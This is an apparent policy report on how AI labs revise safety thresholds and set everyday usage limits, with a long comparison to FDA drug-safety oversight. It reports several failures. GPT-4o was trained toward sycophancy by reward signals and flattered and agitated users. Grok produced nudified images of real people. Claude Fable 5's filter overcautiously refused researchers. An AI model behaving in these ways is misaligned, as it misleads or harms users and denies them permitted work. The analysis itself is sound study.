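Anthropic's remaining research threshold came under pressure that autumn. METR reviewed the company's August 2026 Risk Report and judged that the report understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. On 5 November METR published its independent assessment, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research.

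METR's estimate resembles Anthropic's threshold, which a model crosses if it could compress two years of progress into one. But Anthropic compares progress with the average pace from 2018 to 2024, and METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and results.

On 10 November, the day after it launched Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic declared in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. Under the policy, either is enough.

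Anthropic's declaration came five days after METR's assessment, which may have prompted it. Securities law might also have encouraged candour, because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing. Or Anthropic may have reached its conclusion independently.

Declaring the threshold met also committed Anthropic to less than it would have under the old policy. GovAI says that under version 3.0, crossing this threshold commits the company to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". The declaration can also trigger a compulsory outside review, but not a pause. This fits Anthropic's argument that companies will be more honest about crossing a threshold when doing so has fewer consequences, but such a threshold also does little to restrain them.

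### Better knowledge or pressure

The labs say they made these revisions because they have learned more. They wrote their first thresholds before anyone had built a model close to reaching them, and some of the original wording has proved hard to test. Pressure to launch would also lead a company to find faults in a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

Timing alone can't show whether a lab revised a policy because of an upcoming launch. If a lab releases a model every three months, a revision on a random date has about a 9% chance of falling in the eight days before a launch. That makes the timing of Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard suspicious, but critics notice such cases because of their suspicious timing. By 2026 the labs were releasing models so often that almost any revision would fall close to a launch.

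Most of the revisions that loosened a lab's policy reduced what the lab had to do or prove before going ahead, while many of those that tightened one dealt with what the lab would publish or let others review. This pattern could have arisen because labs learned that their early promises were unrealistic, as Anthropic argues, but pressure on the labs is a more direct explanation. The main exception is OpenAI's August 2026 response, which imposed expensive new requirements on its own research.

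Competition makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. Anthropic publicly cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason to drop the pause, and a separate safety team would have faced the same competition. There is also no public evidence that a product team wrote any of these changes, and OpenAI dropped persuasion more than a year before it moved safety under research. The pressure seems to act on each company's leaders, who are responsible for both usefulness and misuse limits however they arrange the teams below them.

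Dated drafts would be good evidence of why a lab revised a threshold. If staff proposed the revision before they saw the next model's results, those results can't have motivated it. A lab that wanted to be believed could timestamp its proposals and later show them to an outside reviewer.

Labs could also judge each new model under both the old and new rules. OpenAI did something similar when it was replacing two of its biology tests for the Critical level with three others, and published Astra's results on all five. Astra scored below the threshold on every test, so the switch did not change its rating. Anthropic could disclose whether its security for Opus 4 would have met the original standard on insiders. If so, the narrower wording gave the company no advantage at launch.

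A lab that revises its thresholds because it has learned something should sometimes make them stricter just before a launch, so that a model that would have passed fails. None of the changes in the table is known to have done this. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI planned to revise its Preparedness Framework after Astra approached the Critical level. If OpenAI makes August's monitoring and security controls permanent requirements, that would suggest it learned from the episode. If it instead raises the Critical threshold so that a model as capable as Astra would fall below it, pressure would be the more likely explanation.

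## What happened to everyday limits when product results were at stake

Product and policy staff adjust the limits on ordinary users far more often than labs revise their safety frameworks. Outsiders usually find out how staff made these decisions only when a company apologises, a document leaks or someone sues.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI calls this sycophancy, and already discouraged it in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The rule restricts the model rather than the user, so it is not quite a misuse limit, but someone still had to weigh it against usage figures, much as they would a refusal threshold.

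OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

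OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked for harm by malicious users, and no launch test measured sycophancy. Results from the other automated tests were generally good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call".

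*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account, based on The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees said test users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH.

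Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, raised the objection. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its review that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than it admitted.

Users complained immediately. By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. In response to the complaints, OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which ended the obvious flattery within days. But Altman's comments suggest that the restored version, from March, was also too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The milder flattery lasted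 for months, and OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

A team that relies on return visits may count harm as success, because someone in distress who talks to a chatbot for hours every day improves its usage figures. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their problems, since lonely people may use it more.

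Small tests are also bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an A/B test gave each version to 100,000 people and the new version increased this rate by a tenth, about 77 people would show possible signs instead of 70, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had later that year, the same increase would affect 56,000 people. Yet the test would easily detect a one-point rise in the share of users who return each day. In April, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of distress.

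After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. This gives testers' unease more weight, though they still can't veto a launch.

### Meta's rules on chatbots and minors

Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they barred the chatbots from describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules were part of a document of more than 200 pages on what the chatbots could say. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, including its chief ethicist. Reuters reported this in an August 2025 investigation, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

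Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were errors that contradicted company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Three departments had signed off on the document and either missed the passages or accepted them, so the extra approvals did not protect children.

DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, describes internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in court as part of a lawsuit. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbot characters who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the company's global safety head, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots.

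The messages conflict on what chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted. One employee wrote that he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance, which Sinha and Davis also wanted. According to notes from a meeting that February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to allow adults racier conversations. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

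The state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations. Meta says the state chose documents selectively. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited, so they are second-hand evidence of his views. The messages, as Reuters reported them, also contain no usage figures, so they don't show how much Meta expected to gain.

The court's findings are narrower than the state's allegations. After two trials, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (August 2026) concluded that Meta should have expected teenagers and others to use its chatbots in harmful ways. The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with the chatbots. He also found that Meta had designed its platforms to maximise engagement in ways that harmed teenagers,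 but this finding concerned social media features such as notifications and endless scrolling. The judgment's section on chatbots does not address who rejected parental controls or why.

Meta had already suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version. PBS (2026) reported that the court's order has no deadline for the new safety measures and that Meta planned to appeal.

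### Adult content in ChatGPT

OpenAI's dispute over adult content began in much the same way but had a different result. In 2020 its staff disagreed about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Other employees argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

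In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, also discussed the plan with reporters, according to The American Bazaar. There was clearly demand for adult AI platforms, which had raised their share of a market once dominated by OnlyFans from 1.5% to 14.5% in a year, according to research by the investment firm Ark Invest cited in Fortune (2025).

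Ryan Beiermeister, whose product policy team wrote the rules for using OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed the plan. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. According to Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, the company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She says the accusation is "absolutely false". No public evidence establishes which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, seeing a prominent objector leave might have made colleagues more reluctant to speak up.

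OpenAI still kept its limit on erotic chats in ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that the company delayed the feature twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March. One adviser had warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September.

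This outcome suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always loosen limits. Some of the objectors were investors, who presumably wanted OpenAI to make money but also cared about its reputation. Competition probably made a popular new feature attractive, but OpenAI also wanted to concentrate on its core products because Anthropic and Google were catching up. Dropping the feature freed staff for that work.

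### Grok's image editing

In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "nudify" photographs of real people, including children. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* mentions this as trouble OpenAI would want to avoid. xAI's limits were either too loose or too easy to get around, but we can't tell from the images who set them, whether anyone at xAI objected, or what usage figures the company had seen.

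The Grok case differs from the GPT-4o case in who suffered. ChatGPT's users found the flattery irritating and told OpenAI so. The people in the photographs may never have used Grok, while the users who requested the images got what they wanted. A product team that watched only its users' reactions could have thought the feature was a success.

### Limits that were too tight

Companies also set everyday limits too strictly. Security and biology researchers had good reason to complain about the broad filters on Claude Fable 5.

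Anthropic also had good reason to loosen the biology filter two months later, because it had launched with a crude version instead of waiting for a more precise one. In this case, the wish to launch sooner made the everyday limit stricter, and the filter wrongly refused researchers' requests. The correction may have come fairly quickly because the people complaining were customers.

OpenAI's actions after it released GPT-5 are harder to judge. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found the new model better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

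An adult who isn't in distress may reasonably want a warmer chatbot, and OpenAI had added protections since the spring, including searches for discussions of self-harm. But that same month Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore had a good reason and a commercial one to make ChatGPT friendlier. It could have separated these reasons by testing the friendlier personalities on simulated users in crisis and publishing the results.

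Companies can sometimes make false refusals less harmful without changing the threshold, for example by giving users a quick way to appeal. A cautious threshold is then easier to justify. In 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so that it could restrict what minors saw. The news aggregator Particle.news reported in *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* that the system mistook some adults for minors, and that those adults could correct the mistake by verifying their age through another company.

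The New Mexico judgment shows that someone with no stake in a product's revenue, weighing the same trade-off, won't necessarily choose the strictest limit. The judge called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but he rejected the state's strictest proposals for checking younger users' ages, partly because they would keep out people with a right to use the platforms. He also considered the damage to Meta's business, because the order would not bind its competitors, and adopted many of the company's own proposals on problematic use.

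### Whether one owner explains the outcomes

These cases overrepresent failures, because failures reach the press more often than limits that hold. Suppose companies make 1,000 adjustments to everyday limits and 50 go badly. If journalists report half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, they will write 25 stories about failures and 19 about successes. Most of the published cases would be failures, although 95% of the adjustments went well. Limits that are slightly too strict probably get even less coverage, since journalists rarely report that a biologist gave up on a chatbot.

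The GPT-4o update fits the single-owner explanation best. Turley, who oversaw it, also ran the product, and favourable usage figures outweighed another team's objection. But OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A separate safety executive would have seen the same good results and vague concerns, and might well have approved the launch too. Turley might have stopped the launch himself if he had had a good test.

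At Meta, several departments took part in decisions about the chatbots' limits, and the safety staff who objected were not the people building the chatbots. If the employees' messages are accurate, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's growth, still made the final decision on parental controls. Having one person in charge of both growth and limits might explain that decision, but it doesn't explain why three departments approved the written rules. Their reviewers may all have known what the company's leaders wanted, or none of them may have read the 200 pages closely.

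The adult-content dispute began similarly, with a policy team that objected and a chief executive who wanted to go ahead, but the limit stayed in place. One important difference may be that Altman announced the feature months before it was ready. Employees, advisers and investors had time to object, whereas Meta's rules stayed private until Reuters obtained them.

At both OpenAI and Meta, some employees noticed a problem early but could not stop the launch. These cases alone don't show that such employees should have a veto, because we don't know how often testers have doubted updates that turned out to be fine. If only one in ten of the updates they objected to would have caused harm, a veto would block nine good updates for every bad one. A company could measure this by recording every objection, including those it overruled, and checking a year later which were right.

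## Drug regulation: approval, safety monitoring and quality control

For decades, drug safety staff at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could object to decisions but not make them, much like the employees who raised concerns at OpenAI and Meta. The FDA doesn't sell drugs, so its history also shows what can go wrong when the people who set the limits don't stand to profit.

### Two offices with unequal power

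A company can sell a new drug in the United States only after FDA judges that the drug's known benefits outweigh its known risks. Some dangers appear only later, when many more people are taking the drug. In the mid-2000s, FDA's Office of New Drugs decided whether to approve a drug, and its Office of Drug Safety looked for harm afterwards. But the safety office could only advise on what to do about any harm it found. The Office of New Drugs also made that decision, which could mean negotiating a stronger warning with the manufacturer or proposing to withdraw the drug.

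The approval office was also much larger than the safety office, with 715 staff to 106, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The safety office's main monitoring division wrote about 600 analyses in 2004. The approval office had requested 71% of them, and the division had started only 7% on its own initiative.

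This arrangement had a reasonable justification. The approval office's senior decision-makers were physicians who knew the disease and the alternative treatments, and a drug that harms some patients may still be worth keeping if nothing else works. FDA estimated that the office spent 51% of its time on safety. However, when a drug turned out to be dangerous, the people who had approved it had to decide whether approving it had been a mistake.

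The FDA's approval office also worked to deadlines. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the agency fees to speed up reviews, and it has agreed to decide on most applications by set dates. By 2005 these fees covered more than half of the approval office's spending. The safety office's monitoring of drugs already on sale had no such deadlines.

### Vioxx

FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in May 1999. It was meant to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Evidence that it could cause heart attacks built up over the next five years:

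| Evidence | Comparison | Result for Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR trial, November 2000 | High dose against naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 patients | About five times as many heart attacks |
| Study by FDA and Kaiser Permanente, August 2004 | Against Celebrex, a rival drug, using patient records | 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden death at high doses, 1.5 times at low doses |
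| APPROVe trial, September 2004 | Standard dose against a placebo in 2,586 patients | About twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events |

The VIGOR trial had no placebo group, so its result was ambiguous. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx was safe. In 2002 a large study of patient records found that naproxen had no such effect, and another linked high doses of Vioxx to twice the usual risk. The FDA added information about heart attacks to the label that year but left it out of the "Warnings" section. Doctors kept prescribing the high dose as often as before.

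David Graham, a senior scientist in the safety office, led the 2004 study of patient records. The study covered 1.39 million Kaiser patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. Graham concluded that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose.

He described what followed to a Senate committee in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*. The head of the approval office suggested by email that he change his conclusions, because FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. Managers in his own office threatened to stop him from presenting the study at a conference. At a meeting on 22 September, one of them called the study "a scientific rumor". Merck withdrew Vioxx eight days later because of the APPROVe results.

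Graham told the senators it was "an inherent conflict of interest" for the group that approved a drug to decide what to do about its dangers. He said approvers saw a drug as their child and usually reacted to bad news with denial. The next greatest obstacle, he said, was the safety office's own managers, because they thought their job was to please the approval office. A separate safety team at an AI lab could have the same problem if its managers depended on the goodwill of the people launching the model.

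He also objected to the standard of proof. By his account, the approval office treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it was not. Requiring that much certainty about a drug's benefits keeps useless drugs off the market, but requiring it about harm can leave dangerous drugs on sale. By the formula for refusal thresholds, restricting a drug only when the probability that it is too dangerous is above 95% makes sense if restricting a safe drug is 19 times as bad as leaving a dangerous one on sale. This is only a rough translation, because a statistical test at the 95% level doesn't directly give the probability that a drug is dangerous.

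Graham was not a neutral witness, and his estimates of the harm varied widely. His study estimated nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden deaths, but he told the senators that 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic, based on the risks in Merck's trials.

The FDA chose Sandra Kweder, the deputy director of the approval office, to answer Graham. Her prepared testimony, *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004), opens with the "unmistakable and significant health benefits" of modern drugs. HealthDay reported that she also described a five-step plan to strengthen drug safety. According to Pink Sheet's *“Independent” Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*, she conceded that an independent safety office was worth considering. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* cites a Washington Post report that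 FDA managers had made anonymous calls to a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit Graham.

### The 2006 reviews and the 2007 law

GAO examined how FDA had handled four other drugs with safety problems, three of which had left the market. It found no clear criteria for when the agency should act on a safety problem or what it should do. The approval office had sometimes excluded safety staff from meetings of outside advisers. The safety office often didn't know what happened to its recommendations, because its managers did not systematically track them or the replies. FDA had procedures for resolving internal disputes, but nobody had used them, and staff might not have trusted them to be independent.

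The safety office also had eight directors in ten years, four of them acting. Staff told GAO that the turnover had hurt morale, and one added that it helps if the office's leaders know the history of a safety problem, because these problems can take a long time to resolve. GAO warned that its four cases might not be typical, and it didn't judge whether FDA's scientific decisions were right.

The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, published its own review, *The Future of Drug Safety*, in September 2006. It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that a member of the safety office join the team reviewing each new drug. It did not propose a separate safety agency. It also recommended that the head of the FDA serve a fixed six-year term, to make the agency's leadership more stable.

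Before 2007, FDA had to negotiate most safety measures with manufacturers. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which Congress passed that year, let the agency order new studies and label changes after approving a drug, and require special safety programmes for risky drugs. The act also required FDA to build a system that searches health records for signs of harm, so that it would rely less on voluntary reports from doctors.

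The act gave the safety office a stronger role in some decisions. For example, FDA must consult both offices before it requires a special safety programme. But consultation is weaker than the shared authority that the Institute of Medicine wanted, because one office can still disregard the other's advice.

GAO reported in 2009 that FDA had hired more safety staff and begun to transfer some authority to their office, but had no timetable for completing the transfer. In a review published in early 2016, a decade after its first, GAO found that FDA's records of safety issues and required studies were too incomplete and out of date for reliable oversight.

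### Europe's safety committee

In 2012 the European Medicines Agency set up a committee for drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, separate from the committee that recommends whether to approve new drugs. National regulators supply most of the safety committee's members, and the European Commission appoints several independent experts and representatives of patients and health workers.

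The safety committee doesn't have the final say either. For most newer drugs, it sends its recommendation to the approval committee, which gives an opinion to the European Commission. If the approval committee disagrees with the recommendation, it has to explain its scientific reasons in writing, whereas in the American system that GAO described in 2006, a safety recommendation could go unanswered.

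The case of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid that hospitals gave to patients who had lost blood, shows the limits of the safety committee's power. In January 2018, the committee recommended suspending the product because doctors were still giving it to patients whom it could harm. The Commission asked whether some patients had no good alternative. The committee repeated its advice, but in June a group of national regulators decided to keep the product on sale with tighter controls. A later study found that doctors were still ignoring the restrictions, and the Commission suspended the product in 2022. Throughout those four years, the public could see what the committee had recommended and who had decided against it.

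### Approvals just before a deadline

FDA's deadlines let researchers test whether pressure to decide affects the quality of decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (New England Journal of Medicine, March 2008), compared drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Among those approved near a deadline, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", FDA's most serious warning, as did 3% of the others.

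The FDA said it could not reproduce the researchers' numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, objected that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Such approvals were a minority in the researchers' data.

The researchers published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so even a few errors can noticeably change the percentages.

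Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA's decisions. An urgent drug with a six-month deadline, if still under review, was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate fell steeply after the deadline, and there was no such peak before 1992.

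They then looked at the safety records of 337 drugs. For drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.9 times as high. They adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the manufacturer's experience. Their explanation is that reviewers under time pressure cut short the last stage, when they settle the wording of warnings and plan how to manage risks.

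Difficult applications could instead take longer to review and so end up near the deadline more often. That would make the deadline look harmful even if it had no effect. But the comparison group also contains drugs approved after the deadline, which should include many of the most difficult cases.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli report in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 paper, so each side was defending its earlier position.

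Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid the argument about the FDA's official dates by looking at surges in drug approvals around the world in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. This makes it more likely that hurrying does some damage, although these approvals could also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

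The change in timing is well established, but the effect on safety is only plausible. Such an effect would fit the theory of multitask incentives, since anyone can see a missed deadline while a missed risk may stay hidden for years. It would also mean that deadlines can distort judgement even when nobody earns a bonus for meeting them. Delay can also do harm, because patients may die waiting for a good drug.

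### The power to reject a batch

Drug companies also have to separate some duties internally. A federal rule, 21 CFR 211.22, requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs.

Suppose a factory has made a batch of tablets, and the specification requires each to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. A test finds an average of 93%. The production manager has a customer waiting and thinks the difference is too small to matter. She may be right, but she can't release the batch if the quality unit rejects it. She also can't lower the minimum to 90% by herself, because the same rule requires the unit to approve any specification that affects a drug's strength or purity.

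The unit therefore does several of the six tasks that go into a limit. It can block a product, and it controls changes to the standard it uses to judge that product. The safety office at FDA could do neither in 2006. An AI lab could give similar authority to a team that neither builds nor sells the model. A product manager could then propose a looser biology filter but could not put it into use alone.

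The quality unit still works for the company. The rule doesn't specify who sets the pay of the unit's staff or which executive they report to, and a manager could pressure or replace them. However, the unit has legal backing, because a company that ships drugs in breach of the manufacturing rules is breaking the law, and FDA inspectors can read its production records.

### Checking how people run a study

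Another federal rule, 21 CFR 58.35, covers the laboratory and animal studies that companies use to support an application. FDA introduced it in the late 1970s, after inspectors found careless and falsified studies. Each laboratory must have a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of" the people running the study it checks. A small laboratory can still comply, because a scientist may check a colleague's study while running a different one.

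The unit inspects work in progress for unauthorised departures from the written plan. It then checks that the final report matches the raw data, and signs a statement of when it inspected. It reports problems to the study's director and the laboratory's management, but can't stop a study or decide whether a drug is safe. FDA inspectors may examine its procedures but don't routinely read its findings, so its staff have less reason to soften them.

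This kind of check would catch some biases in tests of AI models. If a team planned to run a biology test once but ran it three times and reported the lowest score, an inspector who had the plan and the logs would notice, even without knowing how much danger the score indicated. But if the plan itself called for an easy test, she would find nothing wrong.

### One interim look at a trial

Large clinical trials often have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who see the results while the trial is running. The company sponsoring the trial does not see these interim results, because staff who knew the drug was doing badly might recruit different patients or change what the trial measured.

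Imagine a trial in which 2,000 people with heart failure receive either a new drug or a placebo. The plan is to continue until 160 patients have died, with one interim look after 80 deaths:

1. A statistician who doesn't work for the sponsor finds out which patients took the drug and counts the deaths in each group. There have been 30 among those on the drug and 50 among those on the placebo.
2. The committee meets in private and asks how easily this could be chance. If the drug did nothing, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.
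3. The committee compares this with a rule that everyone agreed before the trial. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false positive, but testing at 5% both halfway and at the end would raise the total risk to about 8%. A common rule therefore demands much stronger evidence at the halfway point, a result that chance would produce only about 0.5% of the time. With 80 deaths, that means a split of roughly 27 to 53.
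4. The result falls short, so the committee tells the sponsor to continue. It doesn't disclose the numbers.

If the figures were reversed, with 50 deaths on the drug, the committee would probably recommend stopping. Most committees need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because the people in it are at risk. This lower threshold addresses part of Graham's complaint about the 95% standard. The committee can also decide how much evidence of harm is enough before it knows whether there is any.

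The committee for the APPROVe trial recommended stopping the trial early because of heart risks, and Merck withdrew Vioxx within days. The committee had achieved more in one meeting than Graham had in several years, but it also had better evidence, from a randomised placebo-controlled trial.

These committees are not fully independent. The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members and can reject their advice, but a sponsor that ignored a recommendation to stop a trial would have to explain itself to regulators and possibly to a court. FDA requires a committee only in a few situations, such as emergency research on patients who can't give consent.

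### Faster reviews and a thinner agency

In 2025 FDA Commissioner Marty Makary started a pilot that gave selected companies vouchers for drugs serving one of five national priorities. The agency aimed to review these drugs in one to two months, while the normal deadline is six months for urgent drugs and ten for most others. Peter Stein, a former head of FDA's approval office, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals.

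McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, counts 22 vouchers and reports that FDA has awarded none since Makary left in May 2026. The health department says the pilot continues, but Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that FDA has quietly shelved it. It is too early to know whether the faster reviews missed anything, since drug risks can take years to emerge, as the dangers of Vioxx took five years to become clear.

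An FDA reorganisation took effect in October 2026. According to NOTUS's *The FDA Is Officially Codifying DOGE-Era Changes*, a central office takes over personnel, finance and computing from the drug centre and its counterparts, and the agency is changing how it uses specialised inspectors. The reported changes don't move decisions between the approval and safety offices. But an office's independence also depends on whether it can hire, and the central office can now affect both offices through its control of personnel.

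Staffing may matter more than how a regulator is organised. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still short of staff after a mass departure in 2025. Managers who have to meet review deadlines with fewer staff may take time from safety monitoring, which has fewer deadlines.

The agency's leadership is also unsettled. The drug centre got a permanent director in September (RAPS, *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*). But the agency as a whole again has an acting head, and some analysts expect this to last for the rest of the president's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The Institute of Medicine proposed a fixed six-year term for the commissioner to prevent this kind of turnover.

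### What carries over to AI

The FDA staff who approved Vioxx earned nothing from its sales, yet by Graham's account they resisted evidence against it. If he is right, pride in an earlier decision and a wish to avoid conflict can be enough to bias a safety judgement. An AI lab's leaders have those motives and also share in the revenue. Having someone else decide whether to tighten a limit after launch would therefore help more than removing launch bonuses.

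GAO's simplest recommendation, to record every safety concern and what happened to it, would suit an AI lab well, as would Europe's rule that anyone who overrides the safety committee must explain why in writing. Both would leave the decision with the people responsible for the product and make it easier to see later who had been right.

Labs could also adapt the monitoring committee to the gradual release of a new model. When OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT-4o, a separate group could have watched the test users for signs of distress, using a rule agreed in advance for when to stop. The test would have had to be much larger for this to work.

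Other parts of drug regulation depend on conditions that don't hold for AI. A drug is a fixed substance with a known dose, and its manufacturer can't change it without telling the FDA. A lab can retrain a model or adjust its filters several times in the months after release, so a trial of one version may be of little use in judging the next. Experts also disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer in biology, so such answers are harder to check for than whether a batch of tablets meets its specification.

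Harm from drugs is also easier to trace than harm from AI misuse, whose victims may never know that a model was involved. Drug harm mostly happens to the person who took the drug, and that person or a doctor has a reason to report it. GAO reported in 2006 that FDA was receiving over 400,000 such reports a year. Even so, measuring the heart attack risk from Vioxx outside a trial took a study of 1.39 million patients' records, because heart attacks are so common even without the drug.

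The greatest difference from drug regulation is that people who misuse AI adapt. A well-run trial can estimate how often a drug's side effects will occur because they don't change in response to a warning label. Opioids are a partial exception, since some users learn to defeat tablets designed to prevent abuse. Attackers keep looking for new ways around an AI model's filters, so a lab's monitoring team needs the power to tighten a limit within hours.

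A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and this requirement gives the quality unit and the monitoring committee much of their influence. The company listens to the committee partly because the FDA will eventually read the trial results. AI developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, so a lab that copied these bodies would have to give them the authority that, for drug companies, comes partly from the law.

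## Export control: promoting sales and restricting them

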